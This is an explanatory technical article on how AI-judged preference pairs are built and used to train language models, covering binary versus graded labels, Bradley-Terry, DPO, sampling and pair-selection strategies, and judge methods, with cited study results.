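# Preference pairs labelled by AI judges: binary versus graded labels

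## What a preference pair is and how it trains a model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt and a label that compares them. Once a language model can write fluent text and follow instructions, developers train it on these pairs to push it towards the answers people want. The labels originally came from people, but in most popular open datasets they now come from an AI judge, a second language model prompted to compare or score responses. A judge can return a binary label, which identifies only the better response, or a graded label, such as "slightly better" or "70% likely to be preferred". Training usually keeps only which response was preferred and discards the grade.

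### Where the two responses come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To answer a prompt, the software picks a token, appends it and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Here $\pi$ stands for policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model being trained.

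Sampling means picking each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different response each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the responses vary. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always at temperatures close to 0. In an early example, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers sampled two outputs from the model they wanted to train, usually at temperature 1, and asked labellers which was better.

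For example, a user might ask for a message declining a friend's wedding invitation. Response A is brief and plain: "Thank you so much for inviting me. I'm sorry, but I can't be there. I hope you both have a lovely day." Response B is four warm paragraphs that recall how the couple met, apologise twice and offer dinner after the honeymoon. Neither response is wrong, but if the label favours A, then A is the chosen response and B is the rejected one.

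### Why compare at all

The alternative to using preference pairs is to write good answers for the model to imitate, which is far harder than telling a good answer from a bad one, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This holds for AI judges as well as for people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, also relied on judging being easier than demonstrating, but for tasks outside language. They showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which most people can recognise but few could specify in code.

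Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning. Scores also depend on the scorer, so one worker may give a response 3 out of 4 where another gives it 2. A comparison avoids this problem because the same worker judges both responses by the same standard.

People comparing two responses still disagree about which is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, giving the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so two people who had designed the task picked different summaries for roughly one pair in four. Some of that disagreement is error and some is presumably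 taste, and a binary label can't record either. The data was still very useful for training. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Both responses can be correct, or both wrong, and a model can still learn from the difference between them.

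### From human labels to AI labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the company Anthropic, is an early large-scale example of AI labelling. The researchers sampled two responses to each of many prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and had a language model pick the better one according to a written principle. This gave 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

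Cost has since favoured AI judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs under one cent. Widely used open datasets such as UltraFeedback and the one behind the Tülu 3 models use AI ratings. Companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, though. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but a judge biased towards long messages will favour B in every pair like the wedding one, and buying ten times as many labels from it only reinforces that bias in the model being trained.

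### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into something a model can train on is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, it predicts that labellers will pick A three times in four.

It is more convenient to work with scores that can take any value, so one writes each strength as $e^{r}$ and calls $r$ the reward. Dividing top and bottom by the first term then gives

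$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

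Bradley-Terry makes the strong assumption that a single number, the gap, determines both how much better one response is and how reliably people will choose it. It can't represent a case where A is only a little better than B but every reader notices. It also implies that mistakes vanish when the gap is large, but real labellers still make them. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the predicted agreement at a gap of 3 from 0.95 to 0.91.

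### Training a reward model

A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training adjusts its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the loss is derived from that goal.

Let $\ell = 1$ if the labeller picked $y_1$ and $\ell = 0$ if the labeller picked $y_2$, and let $\Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of the label that actually occurred is $\sigma(\Delta)^{\ell}\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))^{1-\ell}$. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign, so that training minimises the quantity, gives the binary cross-entropy:

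$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,\ell \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-\ell)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big].$$

With a binary label one of the two terms is always zero. And since $1-\sigma(\Delta)=\sigma(-\Delta)$, both cases reduce to the same expression in terms of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Training averages this over all the pairs. For a pair with A chosen, the numbers run as follows.

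| Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability that A is preferred | Loss when the label is "A" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The loss falls as the score of the preferred response, A, rises further above B's, but it never reaches zero. Training on a binary label alone would therefore push the gap to widen without limit, whether A is far better or barely better. The rest of the data limits the gap, because responses similar to A sometimes lose there, and so does the common practice of training on the data only once.

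The longer formula also allows graded labels, with $\ell$ anywhere between 0 and 1. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good and recorded this as half a vote for each, which amounts to $\ell = 0.5$. The loss is then lowest when the gap is 0.

Once trained, the reward model scores new responses from the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to get higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy can start producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores for such responses are unreliable.

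### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply up the responses with high reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to 1. A shorthand makes the next step easier to read. Let the shift of a response under a policy $\pi$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable that policy makes it than the reference model does:

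$$s_{\pi}(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,s_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\,\big].$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss, with the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

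$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - s_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\,]\big).$$

The first shift measures how much more probable training has made the chosen response, relative to the reference model. The second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, serves as the reward gap. The function $\sigma$ turns this gap into a probability that the chosen response is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

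At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both shifts are 0 and every pair has a predicted probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 5, the gap is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the predicted probability is 0.73. The gap would also be 1 if the log-probability of A had fallen by 5 and that of B by 15. Lambert describes DPO runs like this, in which both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls further.

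The size of each DPO update varies from pair to pair, but it doesn't account for how strongly the judge preferred one response. Each update is weighted by the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong ordering, which is 0.50 at the start, 0.27 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. Because the weight depends only on the policy's current state, two pairs that the policy orders equally well get the same weight, even if the judge found one choice obvious and had almost no preference in the other.

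DPO is popular because it needs fewer computing resources. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts two models in memory, against four for the reinforcement-learning route. It also reports that DPO has a weakness, which is that it fits mislabelled pairs closely, whereas a separate reward model tends to smooth over them. Lambert reads the comparisons as showing that reinforcement learning performs slightly better, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data.

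### One pair, four labels

Suppose an AI judge reads the two wedding messages and leans towards A. Depending on the developer's setup, the dataset could record this preference in any of these forms (the values are invented).

| Kind of label | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Binary label | A |
| Verbal grade | A is slightly better |
| Score gap | A scores 8 out of 10, B scores 7, so the gap is 1 |
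| Soft label | 0.70 |

The soft label is the probability that the first response, here A, is preferred. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true preference probability, which could come from a vote among several people or from AI scoring. A cut-off at 0.50 turns the soft label into a binary one, but the probability cannot be recovered from the binary label.

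Developers often reduce graded judgments to binary labels. Lambert notes that some early work on language models collected human preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a binary signal to train the reward model. The UltraFeedback recipe pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, without recording how far apart their ratings were.

If the grade is kept, the gap between the judge's scores can't be used directly as a reward gap, because its size depends on the scoring scale. On a ten-point scale, the judge's one-point gap would become a reward gap of 1, which Bradley-Terry converts to a probability of 0.73, which happens to be close to the soft label. But a judge marking out of 100 might give the same two messages 80 and 70, and a reward gap of 10 would mean near certainty.

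Plain DPO gets the same record from all four labels, A chosen and B rejected, and would get that record even if B were much worse. This leaves open what a training algorithm should learn from "slightly", from one point out of ten, or from 0.70, and whether it should learn the same thing from each.

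## Sampling several responses to the same prompt

How much a grade adds to a binary label depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality. Developers influence this gap by choosing the prompts, the randomness of the sampling, the number of responses per prompt and which two to keep.

### From prompt to pair

The prompts often come from the data for the previous training stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written answers. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a family of Chinese models for which they held back 10% of the SFT prompts for preference training. They aimed for a wide range of subjects and difficulty, and added cases that an earlier version of the model had handled badly.

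Besides the temperature, developers often set top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens. Suppose five tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03. With top-p at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches at least 0.95, which takes four. It drops the fifth and rescales the other four so that they sum to 1. Very unlikely tokens are often mistakes, and a long response offers many chances to pick one. If 1% of the probability at every step were on tokens that would spoil the text, only about 5% of 300-token responses would avoid them all. Recent recipes use temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, often with top-p at 0.95. Lower temperatures give cleaner responses that differ less, so the judge has fewer differences to compare.

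The model then answers the prompt twice, without seeing its first answer when it writes the second. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) writes this as a product:

$$P(x, y_1, y_2) = \mu(x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts. Since both responses come from the same distribution, neither has a head start. Before anyone reads them, each is equally likely to be the better one.

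Some pairs are useless because the two responses are identical. If a model answers a question with the single word "Paris" 90% of the time, at least 81% of its pairs will contain the same response twice. In DPO, identical responses have equal shifts, so the reward gap stays at 0 and the loss at 0.69 whatever the policy does. A judge that must choose between them will still return a label, but that label is noise. Developers therefore remove exact copies, and often near-copies, before sending the remaining pairs to the judge. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They did this to keep the same material from appearing in both training and test data.

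### Why both responses usually come from the policy

Preference training moves probability from some responses to others, so it works best on responses the policy might actually give. Suppose the long wedding message came from another model, and the policy would write something like it once in a billion attempts. Users wouldn't notice if training made such messages ten times rarer, but the same label would be much more useful if the policy wrote them half the time.

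Sampling both responses from the policy also removes a shortcut. When the chosen response usually comes from a stronger model, the policy can lower its loss by learning any feature that distinguishes the two models, such as frequent bullet points, whether or not it improves the answer. *More is Less* (2025) reports pitfalls of this kind of mixed data in safety training. It used one pool of six similar-sized models and another of eleven that included GPT-4o.

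Developers also have a technical and a legal reason to sample from their own policy. *MINT* (2026) used one model both to generate the candidates and to serve as DPO's reference model, so that training adjusts the policy relative to what it already tends to write. The legal reason is that many companies restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) excluded data made with GPT, Claude or Llama models for this reason. A developer who samples from its own policy has to worry only about the judge's licence.

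Sampling every response from the policy limits the pairs to answers it can already produce. If all its answers to a hard question are wrong, the chosen response is only the least bad of them. A stronger model could provide a good answer.

Results from 2025 differ on which effect matters more. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, held the training algorithm fixed and varied the source of the data. On-policy data helped mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as maths, and made little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), on-policy pairs were consistently better for Llama-3 but sometimes worse for an older model, Zephyr. The researchers explain this by proposing that a model early in preference training needs examples of good behaviour from other sources, and gains more from its own responses later.

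*AIR* (2025) supports mixing a policy's own responses with those of other models. For each prompt, the researchers collected four responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy and four from other models, then compared different ways of building four pairs from them, keeping the score gaps similar. Pairing one on-policy response with each of the four outside responses worked best, beating pairs made only of outside responses by 1.38 points and pairs made only of on-policy responses by 2.56. This fits the idea that a modest policy has much to learn from better ones, and it suggests that the case for on-policy sampling gets stronger as the policy improves.

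On-policy data also goes stale, because every training step changes the policy. *MINT* samples once and trains once, despite this drift. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle three times, sampling new responses from the latest models. Online DPO samples new pairs throughout training. It was the last training stage for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), whose developers removed the reasoning from each response before scoring it.

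### Two draws, or the best and worst of several

The least compute-intensive way to get a pair is to draw two responses. The usual alternative is to draw $n$ responses, score them all, and keep the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

To see what this buys, suppose the quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The difference between two independent draws, $u_1 - u_2$, is then also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The average size of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

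$$E\,|u_1-u_2| = \sqrt{2}\,s\cdot\sqrt{2/\pi} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s.$$

For larger groups, the expected distance between the best and worst responses is 2.06$s$ with four draws and 2.33$s$ with five. It then grows slowly, reaching about 5.5$s$ with 200.

In many tasks, an answer is simply right or wrong. If the policy answers correctly with probability $q$, two independent samples contain one right and one wrong answer with probability $2q(1-q)$. Four samples contain both outcomes unless all are right or all are wrong, so the probability is $1-q^4-(1-q)^4$.

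| Responses drawn | Expected gap, best to worst | Chance of both a right and a wrong answer, $q=0.5$ | Same, $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13$s$ | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2.06$s$ | 0.875 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 2.33$s$ | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 2.85$s$ | 0.99 | 0.57 |

If a model is right 90% of the time, sampling two responses gives a usable pair on fewer than one prompt in five, and sampling four gives one on about one prompt in three. The rates are the same for a model that is right 10% of the time, because the formula is symmetric in right and wrong responses.

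Larger groups aren't always a better use of compute, though. Four draws on one prompt take as much compute as two draws on each of two prompts. If a developer keeps one pair per prompt, then at $q=0.5$ the single prompt yields 0.875 usable pairs on average, and the two prompts yield 1.0 in total. At $q=0.9$ the figures are 0.34 and 0.36. Drawing two is therefore slightly more efficient when prompts are plentiful and answers are either right or wrong. Drawing four makes more sense when good prompts are scarce, or when quality varies by degree and a wide gap between the paired responses is useful.

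The choice also affects how much a grade could add. Under the normal assumption, when only two responses are drawn, about 28% of pairs differ by less than half a standard deviation, and a grade could mark these pairs as close. Among pairs made from the best and worst of five responses, fewer than 1% are that close.

### What a noisy judge does to the extremes

All this assumes that the judge scores quality accurately. In practice, a response gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it, and the judge probably underrated the lowest-scored response. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses therefore selects for the judge's errors as well as for real differences in quality.

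Suppose the errors are also normal and vary as much as the real quality does. The average score gap is then 1.60$s$ between two draws and 3.29$s$ between the best and worst of five, and only half of that average gap is real in either case. Using the best and worst of five therefore roughly doubles the average overstatement, from 0.80$s$ to 1.64$s$, which makes the size of the score gap more misleading. But it also makes the binary label more reliable, because the judge gets the order wrong in only about 8% of these pairs, compared with 25% of two-draw pairs.

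That improvement in the order could make the trained model much better. Abas and colleagues flipped some labels at random and trained a model with ordinary DPO. Its win rate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 58.7% with clean labels, 56.2% with 10% flipped and 47.6% with 20% flipped.

Real judges, however, can make errors that affect the winner more as the number of draws grows. Suppose a judge wildly overrates one response in a hundred, perhaps because the response sounds confident. With five draws, about 5% of prompts will have such a response. With 200 draws, 87% will, and it will usually be ranked first. Similarly, if the judge is biased towards length, the winning wedding message will get longer as the policy writes more of them.

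### How many draws are worth it

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the limits of best-against-worst selection. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts at temperature 0.8, scored them with a reward model and trained with DPO. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The figures below are win rates corrected for answer length.

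Going from two sampled responses per prompt to five helped all four models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 23.8%, rose to 31.9% when trained on pairs from two responses, and reached 45.2% when trained on the best and worst of five. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 9 points from the same switch. Part of the gain may come from the extra sampling, since five responses per prompt require two and a half times as much generation as two.

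Sampling more than five responses per prompt soon stopped helping. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 46.9% with 20 responses per prompt, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss kept falling as the win rate dropped, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting.

To find out which end of the range was causing the problem, they sorted each prompt's 200 sampled responses by score and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They then trained 21 versions of each of the four models, one for each possible pair of the seven responses, making 84 in all. They repeated some of these runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt.

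| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate, 400 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 below | 48.3% |
| Highest | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | 1 above | 42.3% |
| Highest | 2 above | 28.4% |
| 2 above | 2 below | 50.7% |

The highest-scoring response works well as the chosen one, but the lowest-scoring response is a poor choice for the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues recommend rejecting a response that scores about two standard deviations below the mean. Rejecting a response nearly as good as the chosen one works even worse than rejecting the lowest-scoring one, probably because the two don't differ consistently enough for the policy to learn from.

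They attribute the failure of the lowest response to extreme scores being outliers, and to a very large reward gap leaving the loss almost flat, with little left to learn. This explanation is incomplete, since DPO's loss doesn't include the reward model's scores and starts at 0.69 for every pair. More likely, a terrible rejected response is so easy to tell from the chosen one that the policy soon ranks the pair correctly with high confidence, and DPO then gives the pair almost no weight. The worst of 400 responses may also be broken in a way the policy rarely repeats, so learning to avoid it does little to improve ordinary answers.

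For practical use, they propose taking the lowest of five random draws as the rejected response and the highest of all $n$ as the chosen one. The lowest of five is meant to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean. Under a normal distribution it would be only 1.16 standard deviations below on average, but this seems to matter little, because rejected responses anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gave similar results in the table. With this rule, performance mostly kept improving up to 200 draws.

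Increasing the number of sampled responses from two to five improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 13 points. Going from five to 400 and picking the rejected response well added only four more points, for 80 times the sampling. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the best position for the rejected response may be different for current ones.

Abas and colleagues also avoided the bottom of the range. They paired the top-ranked of four responses with a "hard negative", a lower-ranked response that the reference model finds almost as probable as the winner. *GroupDPO* (2026) used more of the sampled responses, setting the top few for each prompt against the bottom few. It then discarded the scores and treated the responses within each group as unordered, so the training signal was binary even with many scored responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared ways of selecting pairs for online DPO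 under a fixed labelling budget and found that random selection was hard to beat, so choosing pairs carefully before labelling them may not help much.

Much of the other recent evidence on group size comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them and makes those above the group's average more probable. Like a preference pair, the group needs contrast between its responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of groups whose responses are all right or all wrong as $q^n+(1-q)^n$, which is one minus the success-rate formula. In *Search-E1* (2026), cutting the group from five to three lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score by 0.9 points, because groups of three often contained only successes or only failures.

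GRPO works with groups of two responses, but training is less smooth. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared groups of two, four and eight on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that training fluctuated most with two. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that increasing the group size from two to four or eight didn't add new directions to the update; each step still moved the model's parameters along only about two. Larger groups still made learning faster, because the estimates of those directions were more accurate.

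Whether sampling more responses per prompt is worthwhile depends on the computing budget. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), 7-billion-parameter models learned most per prompt with groups of 32 responses, the largest size tested. For a given amount of computing, small groups did better when the budget was low and large groups did better when it was ample. GRPO learns from every response in the group, whereas best-against-worst selection keeps only two, so these results probably overstate how much DPO would gain from large groups.

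### Which prompts are worth sampling

Prompts that the policy gets right about half the time give the most contrast, though contrast isn't all that matters. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates how giving every question eight samples wastes some of them. A hard question may get eight wrong answers and contribute nothing, while an easy one gets more samples than it needs.

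When the judge is a reward model, scores almost always differ, so even a prompt that gets only bad responses yields a "best" and a "worst" one. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether such pairs are useful. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the mean reward of ten sampled responses, with a lower mean indicating a harder prompt. They then paired the best and worst of five responses to each prompt and trained on these pairs with DPO.

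Training on pairs from the hardest quarter of prompts improved the models less than training on pairs from the same number of easier prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 18.1% before this training, 24.2% after training on the hardest quarter and 29.5% after training on the easier prompts. The corresponding scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were 17.6%, 26.0% and 28.6%. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on all of them, by 38.9% to 34.4% for Tülu and by 31.4% to 29.2% for Mistral. A random 30% did slightly worse than the full set, so the gain came from the choice of prompts.

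The researchers tried to improve the chosen responses for the hard prompts, first by taking the best of 20 draws instead of five, and then by using responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither change clearly improved on the full-set result, and one of the two runs with the 70-billion-parameter model's responses fell to 26.1%. They conclude that the limit is the policy's own ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, learned about equally well from hard and easy prompts (34.3% and 34.8%), which supports this conclusion.

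The mean reward may capture more than difficulty, since it also depends on which answers the reward model scores highly, and prompts that earn high rewards may be more like those in AlpacaEval 2. Still, the study shows that a large score gap between two poor answers is less useful than the same gap between a good answer and a mediocre one, and neither a binary label nor a score gap records this difference.

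An experiment with very little data suggests that building more pairs from each prompt can't replace having more prompts. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learning to write sonnets improved slightly with 65 pairs, but not with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts.

### Two recipes: LLM-jp-4 and TeleChat2.5

Liu and colleagues built best-against-worst pairs for LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese models described in October 2026. They took most of their prompts at random from the SFT data and sampled four responses to each at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. They did this separately for the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, so each learned from its own responses. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response in whole numbers, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring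 response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with ties broken at random.

Liu and colleagues then dropped pairs with small score gaps, and pairs in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The length rule would exclude the two wedding messages, however clearly the judge preferred one of them. It protects the model from a judge's bias towards long answers, but it also removes the pairs that would train the model to prefer a much shorter answer when that answer is better.

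This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The counts for one set of Japanese maths problems seem to follow the success-rate formula. The smaller model produced 2,251 pairs when told to reason briefly, 1,200 at medium effort and 478 at high effort. The larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324. A model that solves nearly every problem rarely produces a clear failure for the judge to reject. Other filters may have contributed, since the team also removed responses longer than about 64,000 tokens, which are more common at high effort.

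For the 2025 TeleChat2.5 recipe, Wang and colleagues collected one response from each of several leading open and proprietary models, always taking the most likely token, and added multiple high-temperature samples from their own latest models. Fixed rules scored the answers that a program could check, and an AI judge scored the rest from 0 to 10. The chosen response had to have the top score and at least 8 points. It could come from any model, with ties going to the team's own, but the rejected response always came from one of the team's models. With up to four pairs per prompt, this gave 98,273 pairs.

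This asymmetry makes sense because a rejected response should be a mistake the policy really makes, while a chosen response only has to be good, and another model may have written the only good one. The 4-to-1 mixture that worked best in *AIR* also paired on-policy responses with outside ones. But outside responses don't always help, as the failed attempt to borrow chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model shows.

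Borrowed responses carry a further risk, because DPO can make both responses in a pair less probable, including the good one from outside. Wang and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly rewards the policy for making the chosen response more probable, at a fifth of the weight of an ordinary imitation loss, and found it crucial for performance.

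## How an AI judge turns two responses into a label

An AI judge's prompt contains the user's request, one or both responses, and an instruction to compare or score them. The judge produces token probabilities as well as text, so the developer has to choose how to turn this output into a label. Several common methods can give different labels for the two wedding messages (A is brief and plain, B is four warm paragraphs).

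### Forced choice

The simplest method is to show the judge both responses and ask for "A" or "B". The software records the letter as a binary label. Some prompts also allow a tie. Without that option, the judge has to name a winner even when the two responses are identical. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) had five judges return "A", "B" or "tie" with their reasons, in a fixed format.

Suppose the verdict for the wedding pair is "A". The label would be the same if the judge had almost chosen B.

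### Reading the probabilities of "A" and "B"

Just before the judge writes its letter, it has a probability for every possible next token. Suppose "A" has 0.56, "B" has 0.24, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over words such as "Both" and "Neither". Dividing by the total for the two letters gives a soft label:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})} = \frac{0.56}{0.80} = 0.70.$$

The ratio $P(\text{A})/(P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B}))$ equals $\sigma(\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B}))$, so the difference between the two log-probabilities, here 0.85, corresponds to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

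Bai and colleagues used an AI judge to label their harmlessness data for Constitutional AI in 2022. Their prompt contained the conversation, a principle phrased as a question, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the unfinished line "The answer is:". Several worked examples in the same format came before it to show the judge what to do. They computed the log-probabilities of (A) and (B) as continuations of the unfinished line, normalised them, and used the results as training targets.

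Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One of them begins with the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", followed by an instruction to choose the reply that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The choice of principle can change which response the judge prefers. If the wedding messages went through a similar system, the judge would probably prefer A under a principle about clarity and B under one about warmth. Each label reflects a single principle, but the reward model trains on many pairs, so it learns something like an average of all 16. Bai and colleagues found that drawing principles at random made the reward model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout.

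Reading probabilities takes only one call to the judge, but not every commercial model provides them. Developers can also discard the grade by reducing the probabilities to a binary label. For example, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, recorded the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" from 32 language models, then reduced them to binary labels to match the format of their human data.

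### Counting repeated verdicts

A developer who can see only the judge's text can ask the same question several times at a temperature above 0 and count the answers. Seven votes for A out of ten give a soft label of 0.70. This takes ten calls and is still imprecise. If the judge's long-run share for A is 0.70, ten votes will produce a share of 0.50 or lower about 15% of the time. At temperature 0 the method mostly fails, because the judge gives the same answer each time and the share is 0 or 1.

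Taking the majority vote instead of the share of votes gives a binary label again. If a judge votes three times independently, with a 0.70 chance of choosing A each time, the majority vote is for A 78% of the time. Soumik tested a version of majority voting with one call each at temperatures 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Repeated voting averages out the randomness in the judge's sampling but not its biases, so a unanimous vote for B may only reflect a preference for long messages.

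### Scoring each response alone

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response at a time and gives it a score. If A gets 8 out of 10 and B gets 7, the gap is 1 in A's favour. For larger groups, this takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. Four responses need four calls, whereas comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

Liu and colleagues used pointwise scores for LLM-jp-4. They told the judge to consider usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity, and to ignore how long the model had reasoned before answering. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. That rule would exclude the wedding pair. For safety, which was scored from 1 to 5, the best response had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least 1 point.

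Coarse whole-number scores produce many ties. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.30, which is the sort of distribution one would expect from a decent policy and a generous judge. Two independent responses get the same score with probability

$$0.02^2+0.05^2+0.13^2+0.50^2+0.30^2 \approx 0.36.$$

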